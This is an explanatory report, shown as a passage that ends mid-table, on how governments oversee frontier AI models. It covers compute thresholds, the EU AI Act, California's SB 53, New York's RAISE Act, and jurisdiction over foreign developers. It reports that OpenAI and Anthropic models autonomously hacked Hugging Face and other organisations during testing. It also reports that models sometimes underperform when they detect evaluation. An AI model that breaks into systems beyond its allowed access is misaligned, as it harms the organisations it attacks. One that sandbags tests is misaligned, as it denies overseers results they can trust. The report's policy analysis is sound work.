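# Sovereign AI oversight: how national governments regulate frontier models and what coordination it requires

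## What governments oversee, and why borders matter

Sovereign AI oversight is a national government's supervision of advanced AI models under its own law. It takes in the rules that developers must follow, the tests that officials run on the models, and whatever the government does with the results. The work is hard partly because of where the companies are. A few firms, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable models, while people in almost every country use them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give figures in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review on which nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised. Of the "notable" AI models of 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. (Notable is a looser class than the very best: a model can qualify through citations or historical significance.)

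### Frontier models and how they reach users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as translating, programming and analysing data. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published and 28 countries and the European Union endorsed, says frontier AI covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under both definitions, the threshold rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago no longer qualifies, though it can still do everything it could do then. Lawmakers want a fixed threshold, so some have used the amount of computation that went into training as a stand-in for capability.

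A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units and numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit affects the next. The developer collects and filters an enormous body of text, images and other data, then runs it through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them to reduce the network's mistakes. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines it with selected examples and rewards for good outputs. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so few countries have a frontier developer to regulate.

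Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful requests, to make a system that people can use. GPT-5, for example, was a model, and ChatGPT was the system around it. Testers need to know whether they are testing the model or the system, because a filter in the system can block a dangerous request that the model alone would answer.

A developer can use a finished model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. By late 2026 this internal use had become disputed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician used one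 such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Keeping a model in-house limits who can misuse it, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Rules that apply only once a model is on public sale would miss this stage. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. Some proposals go further, such as one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. During that period, a company could not use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. The podcaster Patel (2026), who discusses the proposal in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the company to release the model to the public during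 the wait.

A developer can release a model in two ways. With a closed model, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for abuse, change the safeguards for everyone at once, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. Researchers and smaller companies benefit a lot because they can study the model and adapt it cheaply. But a user can also remove the safeguards with some further training, which the developer can't see, and nobody can recall the copies. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who already has the file can keep it or post it elsewhere.

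Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year or less at the end of 2025, and said that Chinese developers had become particularly important suppliers of open-weight models. A government that wants to keep a dangerous open-weight model out of circulation has to act before its release, which for most governments means influencing a company in another country.

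### The harms that concern governments

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means that someone uses a model to do harm, such as fraud, blackmail, fake intimate images, cyberattacks, or work on a biological or chemical weapon. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through their own testing that the models would help novices make such weapons.

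AI systems can malfunction even when no user means harm. Mild malfunctions, such as invented facts and faulty code, are familiar. The most extreme is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops at December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for that. Seven months later, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part and found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". The break-in was much less serious than a permanent loss of control, but it happened at one of the best-equipped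 developers in the world.

Wider social effects can come from ordinary, lawful use on a large scale. People may lose work, or may stop checking what an AI system tells them. There is also the matter of dependence: when hospitals, banks and schools in many countries run on the same model, one fault in it can reach all of them at once. Bengio and colleagues call these effects systemic risks. (Under the EU's AI Act the same phrase has another meaning, large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.)

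Any of these harms can affect a country that had no part in building the model. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was facing app store bans in Germany over data protection. The two biggest app stores outside China belong to American companies, so a German ban on a Chinese app depends on firms from a third country. The ban also covers only the app. DeepSeek publishes the weights of models such as R1, and a person in Germany with a suitable computer could still download one. Running the model locally would resolve the German complaint by keeping that person's data from DeepSeek, but it would do nothing about a model that was dangerous in itself.

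### Evaluations and what the developer knows

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. It may be a fixed set of questions, or a simulated workplace in which the model has to finish a task. It may also be an exercise in red-teaming, in which experts attack the model to find ways round its safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government planned tests in four areas:

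- capabilities that would help a criminal or a weapons maker
- effects on society, including manipulation and harms to privacy
- the strength of safeguards and security
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or self-copying

A regulator needs such tests because the developer knows far more about the model than the state does. The developer knows what data went into training, what safety problems came up and how the model scored on internal tests, and keeps much of this to itself. Trade secrets and security are respectable reasons for doing so, but secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material. When the UK government set up its institute, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and outsiders could not verify the results. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates this gap in knowledge.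 Moon (2026) recounts in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* that the victim disclosed the breach first, and the public learned the cause some days later, when OpenAI named its own models.

Officials with access to secret intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers can test for dangers that a company's staff may not be allowed to read about. The UK government gave this as a reason why governments have to run national-security evaluations themselves.

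Evaluations have limits, though. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard benchmarks. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in some experiments they have underperformed when evaluated. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one. The UK government planned from the start never to declare a system "safe" based on its tests.

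### Home states, host states and the power to enforce

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make and enforce rules. Legislators can give a law extraterritorial reach by applying it to every company whose model is used in their country, wherever the company is based. But the company may not obey, and if it has no staff, offices or income in the country, the authorities have no one there to question and no assets to seize.

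A government's oversight of a model depends largely on whether the developer is based in its country. The home state is the country where the developer is based, and a host state is a country where people use a model built elsewhere. One country can be both, as the United States is the home state for OpenAI's models and a host state for DeepSeek's.

The home state usually has more power over a developer, since its courts can reach the company's engineers and directors. That power can extend to what the company does abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store in other countries, and Chatham House reports growing concern about this among US allies. A host state's power depends more on how much the developer wants access to its market. When the European Commission opened investigations into the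 cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft in November 2025, it could have some confidence that both would respond, because neither is likely to leave the European market. A small country that threatens to shut a developer out may have more to lose than the developer does.

*Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's record of a session at the Bletchley summit, contains an early version of the division between home and host governments. The participating governments accepted a growing role in seeing that frontier models "developed within their countries" undergo external evaluation. Host governments remained responsible for protecting their own citizens. The participants also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. These were only plans, with no penalty for a government that did nothing. China had joined the wider declaration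 but is not on the list of participants.

### Two meanings of sovereignty

The word "sovereign" can be confusing here, because "sovereign AI" usually refers to ownership. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) defines it as a policy of placing AI models, infrastructure and data in domestic hands. Singapore budgeted roughly $52 million for SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and France spent about $44 million on new AI chips for a state-owned supercomputer. Governments do this to protect their languages and industries, and because they fear that a foreign supplier might cut them off.

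*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) distinguishes three claims within the term "sovereign AI": control over data centres and cloud services, the ambition to train frontier-class models at home, and the right to set national rules. Sovereignty over oversight is the third, and a country can exercise it without owning any data centres.

Owning a model also does little to bring foreign models under supervision. The second version of SEA-LION builds on Llama 3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, so for nearly every other government the most capable models in use will be foreign. The two kinds of sovereignty do overlap in testing, which requires computers and skilled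 engineers that a national AI programme can supply.

### From Bletchley to the first institutes

The first government institutes for testing frontier models date from November 2023, when the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Countries at the summit agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". That same week, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023) announced a body to develop testing standards and evaluate the most advanced models. The UK turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which the government described as "not a regulator" and which would take no responsibility for release decisions. *National Institutions for AI Safety* (Center for AI Safety) also lists Singapore as having a new body of this kind. In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard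 Lutnick re-established the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to its parent agency, NIST. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its work includes testing leading systems before companies release them. The institutes have also formed an international network.

### What a regulator needs

To oversee a model, a government needs a law that applies to the developer, even if the developer is in another country. It needs access to the model, preferably before its release, and to internal models that may never be released. It needs the technical skill to run hard tests and to recognize when a reassuring score means little. It also needs a way to act on what it finds, such as delaying a release, requiring a fix or restricting the model's use within its borders.

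A government can have some of these without the others. The UK's institute began with expert staff and the cooperation of several leading companies, but no authority over whether models were released. Germany had data-protection law and some leverage over app stores, but no control over weights that anyone could download. A host state with a strict law but no testers of its own would have to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do, or find another government willing to share its test results.

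## Which models and developers a country's rules reach

A law on frontier models needs a test for which models it covers. Most lawmakers start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. They may also consider what the model can do, how much its developer earns or how many people use it, and some let officials add individual models. The state also needs a legal connection to the developer, which can be harder to establish when the company is foreign.

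### The tests in the main laws

| Rules | Models or services | Developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper level | Over 10^25 operations (a presumption), capabilities matching the most advanced models, or designation | Any size, if the model is on the EU market | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Any size; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
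| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | As in California | Starts January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus criteria on technology and risk | Any size; large foreign firms need a local representative | In force since January 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures | Services open to the public in mainland China | Any provider | In force since August 2023 |
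| US executive order | "Covered frontier models" | Companies that agree to take part | Voluntary, since June 2026 |

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for all general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with about a billion parameters (weights) typically takes that much. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, even if its training took 10^24 operations, because its task is narrow. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

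The upper level is for models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The legal test is therefore capability, but the Act treats compute as evidence of it and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training starts. The developer can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on the argument that its safeguards make the model safe.

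The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the official criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the data set and the training compute. Under a later criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the law's starting date. A frontier developer is any company that "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so the law can apply while the model is still in training. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million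 in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have further duties. New York's legislators first defined large developers by compute, then switched to California's revenue figure in an amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports.

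A revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A laboratory with few sales but billions from investors or a government could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and still be exempt.

South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses a compute threshold of 10^26, though its enforcement decree adds criteria on how advanced and how risky the technology is. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have no compute threshold and apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. A company that keeps a model in-house is not covered, however large the model. The US executive order of June 2026 is voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes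 a scheme in which participating companies give the government access before release, so the order covers only developers that agree to take part.

California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and far fewer models are estimated to exceed it. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 in May 2026, and only three above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Anthropic and Google were at least as advanced by then, so the absence of their models from the top group probably means outsiders had too little information to estimate their compute.

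### Estimating training compute

A developer can work out the figure before training begins. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, as a token passes forward through the network. It takes part in about four more on the backward pass, when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights.

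Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

That is seven times the EU's presumption threshold and 72% of the 10^26 threshold. The company would therefore have to notify the European Commission but would not be a frontier developer in California. If it trained the model on 42 trillion tokens, it would exceed both thresholds.

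N counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The European Commission gives the formula (with P in place of N) for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. If the example model had two trillion parameters in total, an official who used that number would get 3.6 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above both thresholds.

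Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The guidelines assume that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed. On those figures, 20,000 H100s would need about 84 days to train the example model. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true amount, and an error of that size would leave the example model between the two thresholds.

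A regulator still has to decide which computation to count. Under the guidelines, the developer counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data, even data it threw away, but not safety tests or failed experiments. If the company in the example used another 2.8 × 10^25 operations for post-training, its total would reach 10^26, although the pre-training run alone was well below that.

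### Where compute misleads

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute, as DeepSeek did with its V3 model. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's figure of 2.788 million hours on H800 chips for the full training. Under the Commission's assumptions for the H100, a similar chip, that comes to about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's presumption threshold. Yet DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1's strong reasoning led legislators in several places to rethink their thresholds.

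The rules are harder to apply when someone other than the original developer fine-tunes a model. The European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, which roughly means that it used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the example model, that would be 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that, so a modification that could matter a great deal for safety falls below the threshold. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications meet the threshold at present.

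In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The EU leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total. Suppose the teacher is the example model and writes one trillion tokens. This takes 8 × 10^23 operations, at two per parameter per token because there is no backward pass. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on those tokens and four trillion others takes another 9 × 10^23. The total is 1.7 × 10^24, about a sixth of the EU's presumption threshold, even if the student has learned the one skill that worried the regulator. An early version of the RAISE Act had a separate, lower threshold for distilled models. CSIS thinks New York's legislators dropped it because other techniques could produce small, powerful models that the word "distilled" would not cover.

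The count excludes computation done when the model is used. A model can reason at length before it answers, or make a thousand attempts at a problem and keep the best. Both can turn a failure into a success without changing the model's weights. A customer in another country may pay for this computation, and the amount spent does not affect the developer's training record.

### Simple thresholds or capability tests

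Even so, there is a serious case for compute thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) agrees that tying scrutiny to dangerous capabilities would be more direct. But people often discover those capabilities only after training or even release, and by then a thief may have copied the model. A compute figure is available before training, and using it keeps the burden on a handful of companies that can easily bear it. Belfield adds that the case would be much weaker if scaling stopped working, or if algorithms or distributed training improved greatly. V3 suggests that algorithms, at least, have improved a good deal.

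Critics object that a rule based on a single number can miss the danger altogether. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, regards the EU's thresholds as a break with the Act's original design, which was technology-neutral and based on how people would use a system. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, writing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

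The EU answers Newsom's objection by letting the Commission designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. This works only if officials notice such a model and have the staff to examine it, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already described the Commission as under-resourced. California's drafters considered and then dropped a weaker version, in which the attorney general could have proposed covering smaller developers but would have needed a new law to cover them.

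Capability tests also have problems, because the developer usually runs the first ones and has an interest in a low score, and the model may underperform. The meaning of "most advanced" changes over time, so a company can't be sure how its model will be classified months later. An auditor can at least use electricity bills and chip records to check whether a model exceeds a compute threshold.

But fixed thresholds go out of date. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. The Commission can change the threshold, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among that year's priorities. Raising the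 threshold would reduce the workload, but it would also exempt older models that are as capable as ever. For example, a threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10^25.

Training compute seems most useful early on, when a government is deciding which training runs to examine. The government can then use evidence of a model's capabilities to decide how strictly to regulate it. The EU's compute-based presumption follows roughly that order, though it will work only if the EU has staff who can judge the evidence.

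### Legal hooks for foreign developers

Most often, a country's rules reach a developer because it places a model on that country's market. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, which Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduces with the July amendments, applies to providers whether or not they are in the EU. The European Commission counts a free download, an app and access over the internet as ways of placing a model on the market. If an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian firm that builds it into a product and sells the product in France, the American developer is normally the provider. If the developer's terms clearly exclude the EU, the Canadian firm is the provider instead.

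The Commission's list also includes internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU, which partly supports the argument for covering unreleased models. This matters in practice because, according to OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. If a company has no assets in the EU, the fine may be uncollectable, since courts elsewhere, including American ones, generally don't enforce foreign penalties. Restricting access works better, because app stores, cloud companies and business customers inside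 the EU have to obey. China's measures similarly allow the authorities to have a non-compliant foreign service blocked. Neither fines nor access restrictions can retrieve an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A required local representative gives officials someone to question. A foreign provider must appoint one before it enters the EU market, although open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt. Under Article 54, the AI Office, which enforces the rules for the Commission, can deal with the representative instead of the provider. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why, which warns the office but leaves it with nobody to question. South Korea's decree requires a representative from foreign AI companies with more than a trillion won (roughly $700 million) in annual revenue, 10 billion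 won from AI services or a million daily users in the country. The maximum fine for not appointing one is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

A state can enforce its rules through servers on its territory. If a foreign developer rents computers there, a court can order the data centre's owner to preserve records or cut off the service, even though the developer owns nothing in the country. SB 1047 would have gone further and required operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were. But the developer can move its work to another country, and a model that runs abroad may reach users over the internet without using a local server.

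A government can set conditions on the models it buys even if it has no jurisdiction over the developer. A ministry can refuse to buy a model unless the developer agrees by contract to hand over documents or allow tests. A small country with a large health service may get more cooperation from a foreign company this way than by threatening a fine. But this gives the ministry no power over a company that doesn't want the contract.

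Export control is mostly useful to states that make what others need. The United States can apply it to its own developers, as it did on 12 June 2026 with a directive that cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. It can also affect a foreign developer with no American assets by stopping suppliers from sending it advanced chips. Belfield proposes making access to these chips conditional on accepting oversight, which would let governments use export control to demand information. A developer with enough older chips could still refuse. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the American export limits of the time.

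## Duties that the law places on developers

Once a law applies to a developer, the duties are much the same in most places. CSIS compared nine frameworks, six of them bills from American states, and found four obligations in every one. The developer has to write a safety framework (a document describing the dangers it will look for and how it will handle them), publish it at least in part, assess each model's risks and act to reduce them. The laws differ more in how officials can check and enforce compliance. In the EU, officials can demand access to the model itself and run their own tests. In California they mostly receive documents, and in Japan a company that ignores the AI law faces no fine.

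### EU duties for models with systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on the model. Article 55 of the AI Act adds four duties for models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

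The Act leaves the method open. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies one in its Safety and Security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Commission as independent experts. The Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, though following the Code isn't conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance some other way. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission.

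A signatory's work starts well before release. Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 1 March that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and plans to release it in September. It must finalize its safety framework by 29 March, four weeks after the notice, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must define tiers of risk, such as rising levels of help a model could give someone building a weapon, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. The company is best placed to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, and the framework must include that estimate.

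While the model is in development, the company runs quick tests, often automated, at points it has chosen in advance, such as set levels of training compute. Before release it carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one that has already proved safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

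The AI Office receives a report on each model, covering the tests, the safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if something such as a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable.

### What the AI Office can do

These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models that were on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

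The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which a company voluntarily explains its practices. If these aren't enough, the office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), as Gao (2026) sets out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The corrective measures include restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. Stan points out that the office can also fine a company for refusing to hand over information or blocking an evaluation, even if it never proves the original breach.

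The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives officials broad power to evaluate models. They can ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the machines that run it. They can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can make the company turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the logs would learn which questions the officials asked, and might train the next model to do well on them.

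The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it looks at any contracts they have had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case if it finds on first examination that a company has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. A fine takes longer because the company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the file under confidentiality terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a published copy of the same regulation, gives 10 August 2026 as the date it took effect. The Commission has five years after a breach to impose a fine, and the 3% maximum would be €600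 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). If the experts suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the office a formal alert, which may lead it to use its powers. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists the panel's other tasks, such as advising on how to classify and test models. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

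Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that they postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay did not affect the powers over general-purpose models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office's role grew. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office alone now supervises an AI system when the same company makes both the system and the model inside it. The office therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model behind it, whereas national authorities might otherwise have supervised ChatGPT.

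### First uses of the EU's powers

The powers took effect shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On 31 July Anthropic said its own models had hacked three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). The Commission was already in talks with both companies.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, calls the supervision before August very cooperative.

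The Commission then hardened its tone. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. By early December the Commission had announced no fine and no restriction on either company's models.

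These cases may depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's commentator concludes that the duties may start only when a company places the model on the market, and the lawyers in Constantin's article think the exemption applies to testing.

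That reading is open to doubt. Some of the duties would make little sense if they began only at release, since the provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts. Signatories of the Code have also accepted that they should manage risks over a model's whole life, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so if a company relies on that reading to refuse to cooperate, the EU's courts will have to decide.

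### California and New York

California's SB 53 relies mainly on public disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. With each new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted versions for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, including models it hasn't released.

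The law defines "catastrophic" narrowly. It covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could involve, for example, a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. CSIS finds similarly high thresholds in all the current state bills it compared, while the EU also counts harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

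SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on what they have done about the report. These provisions are probably the most useful part of the law for a regulator with no testers of its own, because an employee may know that the company's practice no longer matches its published framework.

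Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's duties on developers, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay that, but a public finding that it lied about safety might cost it more in lost business.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS notes that, unlike SB 53, the act has no whistleblower protection.

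Illinois's SB 315, which legislators approved in 2026, goes further by requiring independent audits. New York and California both considered a similar requirement but dropped it.

### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump's administration wants to replace these state laws with a single light-touch national law. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a law that would override existing and future state rules.

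An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that a state had overstepped its powers, and otherwise only Congress can override the states. CSIS, whose analysis ends in June 2026, describes a federal law as still only a goal and suggests that Congress could base one on the duties that state laws already share. A federal law could let companies file one set of reports instead of several. Its effect on Californians would depend on whether Congress kept duties as strict as SB 53's or removed them.

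### South Korea and Japan

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also have a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must report on these measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to correct it. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to about $20,000, the same maximum as for a company without a local representative. When the law took effect in January 2026, the ministry said it would not impose fines for at least a year.

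Japan's AI promotion law of 2025 places even lighter duties on developers. Under it, the government commits to supporting AI research and use and asks companies to cooperate with its policy. Officials can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved. The law sets no fines and gives officials no power to order a model off the market, so they depend on the companies' goodwill and on other laws, such as privacy and copyright law.

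### One incident under five laws

In mid-2025 only China and the EU required incident reports about general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). American state laws requiring such reports came later, and their deadlines differ.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
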